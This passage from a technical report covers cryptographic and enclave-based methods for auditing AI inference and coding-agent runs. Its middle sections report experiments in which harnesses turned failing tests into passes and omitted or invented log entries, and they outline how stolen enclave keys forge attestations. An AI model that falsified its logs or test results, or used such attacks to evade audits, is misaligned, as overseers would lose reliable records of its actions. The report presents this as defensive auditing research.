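The relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code took 3.7 milliseconds outside an enclave, so the enclave and sidecar accounted for 2.0 milliseconds. Larger requests took longer because every byte must be encrypted and carried across the enclave boundary. The relay added 52 milliseconds to a 1 MB request and 183 milliseconds to a 4 MB request. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. These delays would be small for a coding agent that waits several seconds for each response.

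The forwarding code is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to read or give to a coding agent. To test how well coding agents could review it, the researchers planted ten flaws in separate copies of the code. Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight, missing one flaw in how the program matched destinations to addresses and another that let the operator's server change the model named in a request. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version.

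The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if a malicious operator's flaws were just like the planted ones, finding ten out of ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to about a quarter. A real attacker would also try to hide the flaw. Customers must trust the enclave toolkit, the base system and the compiler too, none of which is included in the 851 lines. A coding agent that examines the relay's code should connect to its model by another route, because a dishonest relay could edit the agent's findings.

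### What AEGIS assumes

AEGIS assumes an honest provider, because if the provider substituted a cheaper model, the enclave would still deliver that model's response unaltered. It also assumes that the enclave hardware works as intended and that nobody can forge its signatures.

The enclave identifies the provider by its website certificate. If one of the companies that issue certificates were compromised, an attacker could obtain a false certificate and impersonate the provider. The operator is well placed to carry out this impersonation because its server carries all the enclave's traffic.

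The operator also sees the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a response. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed text from such patterns, and note that a relay operator could do this more easily than an outsider. Padding the pieces inside the enclave would hide their sizes, but AEGIS does not yet pad them.

AEGIS leaves little evidence for the auditor who arrives a month later. The client could verify during the session that the install command came from the provider unaltered, but its saved copy does not prove this to anyone else, for the same reason that a saved TLS session doesn't. Xie and colleagues suggest that the enclave could also sign receipts for later checking.

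### Running the model itself in an enclave

An enclave can provide evidence of computation integrity only if the model runs inside it. Large models run on GPUs or similar chips, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. NVIDIA's H100 and newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for this. An enclave on the main processor encrypts the data it sends to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data in its own isolated memory and produces its own attestation. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes an early prototype at Stanford in which a laptop checks both chips before it sends a prompt.

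Attesting a model server does not automatically prove which weights it used. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave holds a general program that can load and run many models, and the program's measurement is the same whether it loads a large model or a small one. To show which model answered, the program would also have to hash the weights it loaded and include the hash in the signed statement. An auditor could then compare that hash with the provider's published weight commitment.

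Operators have built these systems mainly to keep prompts and weights private. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a small trusted loader decrypts data, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the results. A separate key server releases the decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code. Anthropic describes this as early research. Because sharing encrypted memory with AI chips is not yet well established, the company relies on its cloud providers for physical security and a trustworthy hypervisor.

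Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which AMD enclaves receive requests from users' devices and Gemini models run on "hardened" TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The user's device checks only the first server, which checks the next one in the chain. Google publishes a hash of each server program before using it, and an outside auditor reviewed the design. At launch, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, though Google planned to allow it.

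This arrangement protects well against a rogue employee or a hacked server, but much less well against Google as a whole. Google designs the TPUs, runs the data centres and checks the TPU servers' attestations. An auditor who distrusts the provider would want somebody else to hold at least one of these roles.

Other services have a separate company check the attestations. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of one of Google Cloud's confidential computing services can now have Intel check attestations independently. The AI company Cohere also uses Intel's checking service for its encrypted model hosting, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

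Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the most thorough separation. In 2026 Apple began moving some of its AI services to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on keys from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system and promises to publish all the software for inspection. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

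### Attacks on enclave memory

Since 2025, researchers have broken the main Intel and AMD enclaves several times, often with cheap equipment. Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | Interposer setup costing about $1,000 | SGX attestations |
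| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Interposer costing under $50 | SEV-SNP attestations |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Interposer setup costing under $1,000, control of the operating system | SGX and TDX attestations for any program |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer costing $159, control of the server's software | The measurement of the attacker's own TDX machine |
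| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and startup software, plus a device such as a graphics card | The measurement of the attacker's own SEV-SNP machine |

Keysight (2025) gives the costs of the first two. The interposer attacks exploit a compromise chip makers made when they extended enclaves from 512 MB of memory to a terabyte. To keep large memories fast, the processor encrypts the same value at the same address the same way every time, and it doesn't check that the value it reads back is the latest one.

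Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used the repeated encryption to steal an attestation key. To sign a message, the software picks a secret random number *k* and uses it a few bits at a time to look up entries in a table. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of every table entry and watched which ones the software used. In a table with 16 entries, for example, each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit *k*. The signature satisfies

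*s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where *h* is the hash of the message, *r* and *s* make up the published signature, *d* is the private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a known prime. Anyone who learns *k* can therefore calculate

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

The researchers needed only one signature to steal the key. With the key, they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, even one without an enclave. They also presented a confidential GPU's attestation from another machine as their own, and ran a chat interface for a language model with no protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks.

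A dishonest relay operator could use this attack against the coding agent. It would extract a key from one machine and run an ordinary relay that reads and edits everything. With that key, it could sign the measurement the sidecar expects, the sidecar's nonce and its own certificate, so all the checks would pass. None of the attacks in the table targeted the Nitro Enclaves that AEGIS uses. An operator renting those from Amazon would not normally have physical access to the machine, but the customer would then depend on Amazon's physical security.

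In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used an interposer to discard selected writes to memory, so the processor kept reading old data that still decrypted correctly. This let them control the tables that assign memory to protected machines. They could then start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's stronger memory protection mode did not prevent this, but it did stop them from reading other customers' machines.

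The Mior attack works without an interposer. While an AMD server starts up, a security chip fills in a table of who owns each page of memory. The researchers diverted some of those writes to a graphics card, which left part of the table blank and let the hypervisor change the protections. They could then read and alter a protected machine's memory, and this worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In another test, they gave a malicious machine the measurement of a harmless one.

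### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD treat attacks through the memory hardware as out of scope for their enclaves. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail, and Intel (2025) kept its earlier position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory.

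AMD responded differently to Mior, which needs only the kind of control that SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand. AMD produced a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to send the complete update to server makers in December. Customers remain exposed until their cloud provider installs the update.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a company that rents enclaves from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's building security, but less so when the operator is the suspect, because an operator can open its own servers at any time. According to Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, installing the TEE.fail device takes about three minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as other ways to get access.

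Clients could reduce the risk by accepting attestations only from machines in known, secure locations, as Chuang and colleagues suggest. Apple's hardware ledger allows this, but ordinary attestation identifies only the software, not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine. The problem affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

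### Enclaves compared with proofs

Enclaves add much less delay than proofs of computation. MIRI puts the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs at several orders of magnitude, though FlashProve has since reduced it. By comparison, AEGIS adds only milliseconds, and Lugani and Narjala describe the slowdown from Google's confidential GPUs as minimal. Enclaves also need no surrogate model and can handle long requests like the coding agent's.

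In return, the client has to trust more people. A verifier can rely on a proof even if the provider controls every machine involved, as long as the mathematics and the checking software are sound. An attestation is only as reliable as the chip's design, the maker's protection of its keys and the physical security of the server. A failure in one of these can also do wider damage. The TEE.fail researchers used one key stolen from one machine to forge attestations for programs that had never run in an enclave.

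A stolen signing key also makes old attestations less trustworthy. If the provider shows the auditor an attestation dated the day of the install command, someone who has since extracted the key could have forged it yesterday. A proof doesn't have this weakness, because checking it doesn't depend on a signing key having stayed secret. The provider can publish the attestation's hash on the day of the run, which at least rules out a forgery made with a key stolen later.

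## Linking records across a pipeline and publishing them

A signature, a proof or an attestation usually covers one step of the coding agent's run. The auditor also has to check that the provider answered the request the agent sent, and that the tool server ran the command the provider returned. The parties can make this possible by including hashes of the neighbouring steps in their own records.

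### Hash chains

The hash chain that Guan uses for the pieces of a streamed response can also link the records of a run. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, uses one in a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th record in canonical form, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Changing record 3 changes *h*₃, which changes *h*₄, and so on to the end of the chain. Anyone who kept a later hash can detect the edit.

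A company that holds the only copy can still edit record 3 and recalculate every hash after it, which produces a valid chain. Someone outside the company therefore has to hold at least one of the later hashes.

### Joining two checks

Suppose the provider signs a response containing `pip install requests`, and the tool server signs a receipt for `pip install reqeusts`. An auditor who checks only the signatures would miss the change, because both are valid and neither covers the link between the two steps. The auditor also has to confirm that both documents contain the same hash of the command.

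If the provider and the tool server each commit to the command with their own salt, the two commitments differ even when the command is the same. To compare the commands, either the two parties share one commitment, which means passing the salt along with the command, or the auditor opens both commitments.

Proofs of computation have the same weak point. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so it must also show that each layer started from the previous layer's output. Proofs of neighbouring layers share a commitment to the values passed between those layers, and a hash chain fixes the order of the layers. *VRMaaS* (2026) calls this requirement wiring consistency and adds up the individual proofs' chances of error. If each of 1,000 proofs has at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of letting a false statement pass, the chance that at least one false statement passes is at most 1,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰,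 or about one in 1.1 billion.

*VET Your Agent* extends this to a whole run. It defines an execution trace as a series of steps, each containing the model's output and a set of tool calls with their inputs and results. The verifier accepts the trace if every step's proof is valid and the steps form a consistent transcript. The paper proves that this combined check is sound, but only against attackers that every component can withstand. For example, if a cryptographic proof covers the model and an enclave covers a tool, someone who breaks the enclave can falsify the run.

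An attestation and a proof also need to be linked to each other. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) points out that if a system only sends the two side by side, an attacker can replace either one. To prevent this, the attestation includes a hash of the committed value, and the proof includes a hash of the attestation. If a second model, called a monitor, checks the first one's output, its verdict must also be linked to that output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) signs the verdict together with the evidence for the output, so nobody can attach an approval of one output to another.

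Chains of enclaves are harder to verify because, even if the agent has checked the relay's enclave, it still needs a reason to trust the relay's check of a tool server's enclave. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists a general method for combining attestations across such a chain as an open problem.

### From the request to the executed command

The arrangement below, shown for turn 4 of the coding agent's session, combines sign-c, the signing scheme by Luo and colleagues, with a signed record from the tool server. *Q4*, *C4* and *O4* are the hashes of the request, the install command and the command's output. Each record also contains the session identifier and turn number.

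| Record | Signer | Hash of previous record | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Agent | Last record of turn 3 | Output from turn 3 | *Q4* |
| 2. Response | Provider | Record 1 | *Q4* | *C4* |
| 3. Execution | Tool server | Record 2 | *C4* | *O4* |
| 4. Next request | Agent | Record 3 | *O4* | *Q5* |

The agent sends the hash of each record with its next message, so the provider and the tool server know what to include. Sign-c produces a single hash for all the tool calls in a response and the finish reason. A tool server receives only the call addressed to it, so the provider would have to sign a separate hash for each call.

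A month later the company gives the auditor the four records, the texts behind the hashes, any salts, and evidence that the hash of record 4 was public on the day of the run. The auditor gets the public keys from somewhere other than the relay, and then:

1. checks each signature;
2. hashes the texts and compares the results with the records;
3. checks that each record's input matches the previous record's output, and that it contains the previous record's hash;
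4. checks that the final hash matches the published one;
5. if there is a proof of computation, checks that it covers *Q4*, *C4* and the published weight commitment.

| Finding | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Record 2 has a different request hash from record 1 | The provider signed an answer to a different request. The relay may have changed it, or the agent or provider may have recorded it falsely. |
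| Record 3 has a different command hash from record 2 | The command changed after the provider signed it, at the relay, in the agent or at the tool server. |
| Record 3 is missing | The provider sent the command, but the auditor cannot tell whether it ran. |
| The hashes match but the proof of computation fails | Delivery was intact. The provider may have run another model, or an honest proof may have failed because of rounding. |
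| Every check succeeds and the command contains `reqeusts` | The relay did not write the command. The cause is at the provider or in the request. |

A broken link narrows the search to the parties on either side of it, but often does not show which of them is at fault. In the second row, a working shim would have rejected a command the relay had changed, so the auditor would next look for a fault on the agent's machine.

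A relay that legitimately translates a response would add its own receipt. Guan requires the receipts to link without gaps, so the first must start from the hash of the provider's output, each later one must start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the hash of what the agent received.

### Tool outputs, parallel calls and later turns

The tool server's signature on *O4* proves what the server returned, but not that it was true. If the server reports that the tests passed when they failed, every link still verifies. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from FlashProve-Next's guarantees.

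A second record of the same event can expose a false log entry. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that carry messages between a model and its tools and log each run. They made one harness change a failing test result into a passing one before the model or the log received it. A separate process recorded the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. That record exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

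Parallel calls turn the chain into a branching graph. Suppose one model response contains calls to run the tests and check a licence. Both tool servers put the hash of record 2 in their records, and the agent's next request includes the hashes of both results. The auditor knows to expect two branches because the provider signed the response containing both calls. Without that signed list of calls, the agent could drop the licence check and nobody would notice.

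Later turns need a link to the conversation so far, including any reasoning that the provider keeps hidden. In Song's design, each response comes with a value called a state anchor. Leaving out some identifiers, it is

*S*ᵢ = *H*(*S*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*x*ᵢ), *H*(*y*ᵢ), *H*(*z*ᵢ), *r*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the request, *y*ᵢ the response, *z*ᵢ the hidden history and *r*ᵢ a random value. The proof for the next turn has to open the previous anchor, so the provider can't quietly rewrite the history. It could still go back to turn 3 and continue from there as if turn 4 had never happened. Both versions would be valid chains, and the client can tell them apart only if it has kept its latest anchor.

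Google, like Anthropic, already signs some of the state that passes between turns. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google attaches signatures to Gemini 3's reasoning and tool calls, and that Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. An outside auditor cannot check these signatures.

### Public logs

The company could send its latest hash to one trusted outsider, but that outsider might lose it or collude with the company. A public log reduces this reliance on a single party. Most such logs are modeled on Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, which records website certificates publicly so that site owners can find out if someone has obtained a false certificate for their site.

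The log operator keeps all entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs a statement of the current root and the number of entries. This signed statement is called a tree head. An inclusion proof uses the short list of hashes described for the eight-record example to show that an entry is in the tree. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same structure to agents' actions, cites an earlier design that needed only 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events.

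A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose the log had six entries on Monday and eight on Tuesday. Monday's root was the hash of *h1234* and *h56*. On Tuesday the operator sends a reader *h1234*, *h56* and *h78*, and the reader

1. hashes *h1234* and *h56* together and compares the result with Monday's root;
2. hashes *h56* and *h78* together to get *h5678*;
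3. hashes *h1234* and *h5678* together and compares the result with Tuesday's root.

If both comparisons succeed, Monday's six entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had replaced record 4, the first comparison would fail with the new *h1234*, and the second would fail with the old one.

Logs sometimes add an entry after a delay. Shaw notes that a certificate log first returns a signed promise to include the entry within a fixed time, and that others discover a broken promise only afterwards. An auditor should therefore ask for an inclusion proof as well as the promise.

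### Conflicting histories

A dishonest operator can maintain two trees, showing the company one in which record 4 contains `requests` and the auditor one in which it contains `reqeusts`. Each tree grows consistently, so neither the company nor the auditor would notice a problem alone.

Two readers can detect a cheating operator by comparing their tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator cheated. If the heads have different sizes, either reader can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator cannot produce if it cheated.

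This works only if readers compare tree heads. Some logs therefore use witnesses, independent organisations that sign a tree head only if it extends the last one they signed. Suppose a log has five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Two conflicting heads would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. If readers required only three signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both heads accepted.

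A log also gives each receipt a timestamp that the signer doesn't control. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) uses these timestamps to handle stolen signing keys. Receipts logged before the key's revocation date stay valid and later ones don't, whatever date the signer wrote on them. Auditors can therefore keep relying on old signatures, whereas Flores's draft doesn't allow this once a provider marks a key as retired. A thief can still forge receipts until the key is revoked.

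### Records that nobody wrote

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a party's own log cannot establish that the log is complete. Suppose an agent runs commands A and B and logs both. Now suppose it also runs an unapproved command C but doesn't log it. The log, its signatures and its published hashes are the same in both cases. A check based only on this log must give the same result for both, so it can't reliably certify that nothing is missing.

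Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent to which they added a hash chain. They made it omit a model reply from its log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and the chain verified every time. They also found unplanned omissions in SWE-agent, another widely used harness, which left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because it did not log replies it had rejected.

Records can also disappear in a crash. Shaw set a database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, then crashed it in five runs. The database lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every chain still verified, because the missing records were the newest and the links between the remaining records were intact.

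Shaw's remedy is to send an answer only after the record is safely on disk. With this change, the system lost no record of any decision it had returned, across 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests. It also recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client's two-second deadline, so a recorded approval does not prove that a command ran.

Counters can expose some of the remaining gaps. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent observers at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each observer numbers the messages on its channel. If the auditor receives numbers 1, 2 and 4, number 3 is missing. But the auditor cannot tell from the numbers whether messages are missing from the end, unless someone also recorded the final count, or whether any actions avoided the observed channels.

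### Receipts from the other side

The party that receives a call can keep its own record of it. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, a tool server would produce a receipt as follows:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The tool server handles the call and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
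3. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and submits it to a public log.
4. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

A compromised agent cannot forge these receipts because it never holds the tool server's key. However, Sello has no defence against a tool server that colludes with the agent's operator, and an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. The log operator could also withhold receipts, for example by returning ten when twenty match. The owner could guard against this by downloading the whole log or using several independent logs.

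Many other designs put the signing key on the agent's side. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call, which can expose a model that invents or ignores a result. In *InterSAGE* (2026), an isolated component holds the key, so an attacker who takes over the model can't rewrite earlier entries. Neither method protects an auditor from an operator who controls the signing software.

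Figuera's comparison marks all seven other receipt systems as lacking signatures by the called service. That seems wrong for Signet, since the paper itself describes Signet's tool servers as signing responses with their own keys.

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a working group at the internet standards body IETF, is standardising signed statements about products such as software, together with receipts from public logs. Sello uses the same signature format. In May 2026, Figuera found no draft from the working group that applied it to agents' tool calls, although a separate proposal, AgentROA, included plans to submit agent receipts to compatible logs. In the running example, SCITT could help establish who published the package, but that would not show who wrote the command to install it.

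Adoption is a bigger obstacle than cryptography. Figuera reports that no services use Sello and that they have little incentive to start. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

### Independent traffic records

A company can get a second record without waiting for its tool servers to adopt receipts. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program between the harness and the model, and used another to record processes and file changes. They compared these records with the harness's log. Entries missing from the harness's log had been omitted, and entries found only there had been invented or edited.

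With the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 planted changes. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 changes but also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs, using only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. The researchers reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after reading the results, so the later test is better evidence.

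The researchers also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the later test, and every copy matched the independent record exactly. For the coding agent, the same comparison could reveal a relay's edit, because the company's traffic record would contain the command that arrived and the provider's copy would contain the command the provider sent. But the relay made the request through its own provider account, so the company would need the relay's or the provider's help to get that copy.

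When several incomplete logs exist, the auditor can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Suppose the tool server logged 80 commands, a network monitor logged 60, and 48 appear in both. The monitor caught 48 of the server's 80, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all commands, there were 60 / 0.6 = 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92 different commands, so about eight are missing from both.

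This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that the logs lose records independently. The estimate would be too low if an outage affected both logs or an agent deliberately avoided both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested a version on a system whose logs lost records by themselves. The estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after the researchers had excluded another 23 because of data problems. This version also needed a record of the system's final state. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

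### Measured costs

| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Shaw: save each record before answering | About 45% of server time per decision at low load; a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer |
| Figuera: encrypted receipt from the called service | 467 bytes; 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify |
| Guan: signed response with receipts for changes | 0.95 milliseconds to verify with two changes to the request; 1.5 for a rewritten stream |
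| *VET Your Agent*: notarised TLS session | Usually less than three times as long as a direct call |
| Dai and colleagues: independent traffic record | 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks, or 2.78 times as the researchers stored it |

The figures for Shaw, Figuera and Guan each come from a single computer, and Figuera's leave out the time to reach a public log. A service could submit the receipt after answering, so the agent would not have to wait for the submission.

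Shaw's limit comes mainly from having one chain per customer. Each new record needs the previous record's hash, so the database has to add records one at a time. Four customers with separate chains together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer. A company with many agents could give each session its own chain and publish one Merkle root over all the latest hashes.

### Deleting personal data

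A company may have to delete personal data that appears in an agent's requests, such as a customer's name in a test file. If the chain hashes the text directly, as in Shaw's formula, an auditor cannot recompute a record's hash after its text is deleted.

To keep the text deletable, the company can put only a salted commitment to it in the chain and store the text and salt elsewhere. Deleting the text means erasing both, because anyone who had the salt could still test guesses at the text against the commitment. The record still contains the commitment, so every link still verifies.

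*aiAuthZ* (2026) similarly clears encrypted contents when they are due for deletion but keeps the record, so the chain remains intact.

Data in a public log is harder to remove, because other people may have copied it. With Sello, an owner could destroy the decryption key, but that would make every receipt encrypted to it unreadable. The log would still show which service signed each receipt and which token the agent used. Whether this remaining information counts as personal data is a legal question.

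Deletion also destroys evidence. An auditor could still confirm that record 2 existed on the day of the run, but not that it contained the install command. If the company commits to each field separately, with its own salt, it can delete the customer's name and keep the command. The relay, the provider and the tool server may each have a copy of the name, which the company would have to ask them to delete.

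## What auditors can check with these tools

The auditor in the running example has one response to explain. Other auditors ask broader questions: whether a provider still serves the tested model, whether a published test score is genuine, whether a secret model treats people fairly, and whether a rival state is keeping an agreement about AI.

### Whether the tested model is the served model

Suppose the company chose its coding model because an outside evaluator had found that it rarely installs unsafe packages. As Pogorelec notes, an evaluator has no ordinary way to confirm that the provider serves the model it tested. Weight commitments provide one:

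1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights before the evaluation.
2. The evaluator runs its tests, then asks for proofs of a random sample of the responses.
3. Months later, the company's auditor asks for a proof of the response containing the install command.
4. The auditor checks that all these proofs refer to the same commitment.

Without step 2, the provider could commit to one model and let the evaluator test a more careful one.

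The comparison works only if both commitments cover the weights in the same form. Storing the weights at lower precision changes the commitment. Committing to the same weights again with a new salt also changes it, so the provider has to reuse the original commitment or prove that both open to the same weights. FlashProve's commitment covers an integer surrogate, so an evaluator who tested the floating-point model tested a slightly different model from the one in the commitment.

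The same weights can also produce different outputs in different deployments. For example, a system prompt that recommends a particular package source could change the install command. The provider therefore needs to commit to its system prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights.

Frequent updates cause a different problem, because evaluating a model takes much longer than committing to it. A provider that retrains its model every week needs a new commitment every week, but FlashProve can make one for a 400-billion-weight model in 39 minutes, or about 0.4% of a week on one machine. By contrast, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of one company's alignment tests that will take six weeks. A model updated weekly would go through about six versions in that time.

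The new commitment also doesn't show how much the model has changed. A Merkle tree with one entry per layer would show which layers changed, but not how the changes affected the model's behavior. A practical compromise would be to run a short set of automatic tests on every version and a full evaluation occasionally. The provider could list each version's commitment in a public log, along with the tests that version has passed. The company's auditor could then at least check whether anyone had evaluated the version that wrote the install command.

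### Whether a published test score is genuine

A provider that keeps its weights secret can publish any score it likes. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general system for proving such scores. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover.)

The provider runs its model on every test question and makes a proof for each answer. Each proof contains the same hash of the weights, so the provider can't answer the hard questions with a different model. The provider can then release all the proofs and answers, which lets anyone calculate the score and look for things the provider did not report. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy conceals much better results for white and male faces. Or the provider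 can make one more proof that the individual proofs are valid and that the score follows from them. This keeps the answers private, which prevents competitors from training on them but also prevents outsiders from looking for unreported problems.

Checking a proof took less than three seconds for every model they tried. Making one was a different matter:

| Model | Weights | Time to prove one output | Size of the proving key |
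|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
| Small language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

The proving key is a file the prover has to hold in memory. Proving time depends on the number of operations, which is why the language model took longer than an image generator with four times as many weights.

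The language model also needs a separate proof for each token. HumanEval, one of the tests South and colleagues sampled, has 164 programming problems. If each answer were 100 tokens long, proving the whole test would take one machine about 528 days, though many machines could share the work. They concluded that their system was too slow for frontier models.

Newer proof systems have mostly removed that obstacle for short answers. For a test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each answered with one token, the proofs would take 32 days at nanoGPT's proving speed. FlashProve could prove 1,000 answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 1.6 million times as many weights as nanoGPT, in 42 batches of 223 seconds each, or about 2.6 hours on one GPU. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $8. The proved score would again be that of the integer surrogate.

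A proved score can still be misleading, because the model may have trained on the test questions or the provider may have run the test many times and published the best result. If random choices in the answers move the score by a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points too high on average. To prevent this kind of selection, the provider has to fix the prompts, the grading rules and the source of randomness before the run, ideally with a nonce from the auditor.

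South and colleagues suggest that a regulator could keep a test private to stop providers from training on it. But under their system the provider runs the model and sees the questions, so each private test would be useful only once.

### Audits inside an enclave

An enclave can keep both the auditor's questions and the developer's model weights secret during an audit. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described such audits at a workshop in May 2026. In a simple version, the two sides agree on a test program and load it into an enclave. Each side checks the enclave's attestation before sending its own data, encrypted. The program runs the test, and the enclave releases only a signed statement containing the score and hashes of the weights, the questions and the program.

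Anthropic is considering letting outside parties check the trusted code in its design for confidential inference and run their own key servers. The design is meant for customers' requests, but an auditor with a key server could use it to withhold questions from any program the auditor had not approved.

Running a test in an enclave should take about as much computing as an ordinary test run, whereas FlashProve takes roughly 72 times the ordinary GPU time. Preparation takes more work, because both sides have to review the program and agree on what it may reveal. According to the workshop report, present enclaves are generally unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB each just to hold the weights, and the enclave would have to protect all of them and the links between them.

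The provider usually owns these machines, so it could use one of the physical attacks on enclave memory to read the questions or forge the score. A cautious auditor would therefore want the test to run at a site the provider doesn't control.

### Whether a secret model is fair

South and colleagues' method can prove properties other than accuracy. Suppose a bank uses a secret model to approve loans, and a regulator requires that approval rates for two groups of applicants differ by at most five percentage points. The bank commits to the weights and to a dataset of applications, then proves that the committed model meets the limit on that dataset without revealing the weights or the individual decisions.

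The bank can pass the audit unfairly by choosing the dataset. Suppose the model approves 80% of high-income applicants in each group, but approves 40% of low-income applicants in group A and only 10% in group B.

| Dataset | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group has a low income | 60% | 45% | 15 points | Fail |
| 5% of each group has a low income | 78% | 76.5% | 1.5 points | Pass |

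Both proofs would be valid. South and colleagues suggest also proving facts about the dataset, such as the share of low-income applicants. This would expose the trick in the example, but the bank might select applicants by another characteristic that nobody thought to check.

The audit is safer if the regulator chooses the dataset after the bank has committed to the weights. A bank that knew the dataset beforehand could train a model to be fair only on those applications. The proof establishes the measured gap in approval rates between groups exactly, but even with a random dataset, this can differ from the true gap, which is what the regulator cares about. With 1,000 applicants per group and approval rates near 50%, a measured gap of five percentage points is compatible with a true gap of about 0.6 to 9.4 points.

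The bank could also prove that one model is fair and use another for real customers. South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge decisions. A customer who keeps the application and the decision can later require the bank to prove that the committed model produces that decision from that application.

Each challenge covers one decision, so the regulator would need to pick decisions at random. The application in the proof must also match the one the customer submitted. Otherwise, the bank could lower the stated income of group B's applicants before passing the data to a fair model.

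### Whether a rival state is keeping an agreement

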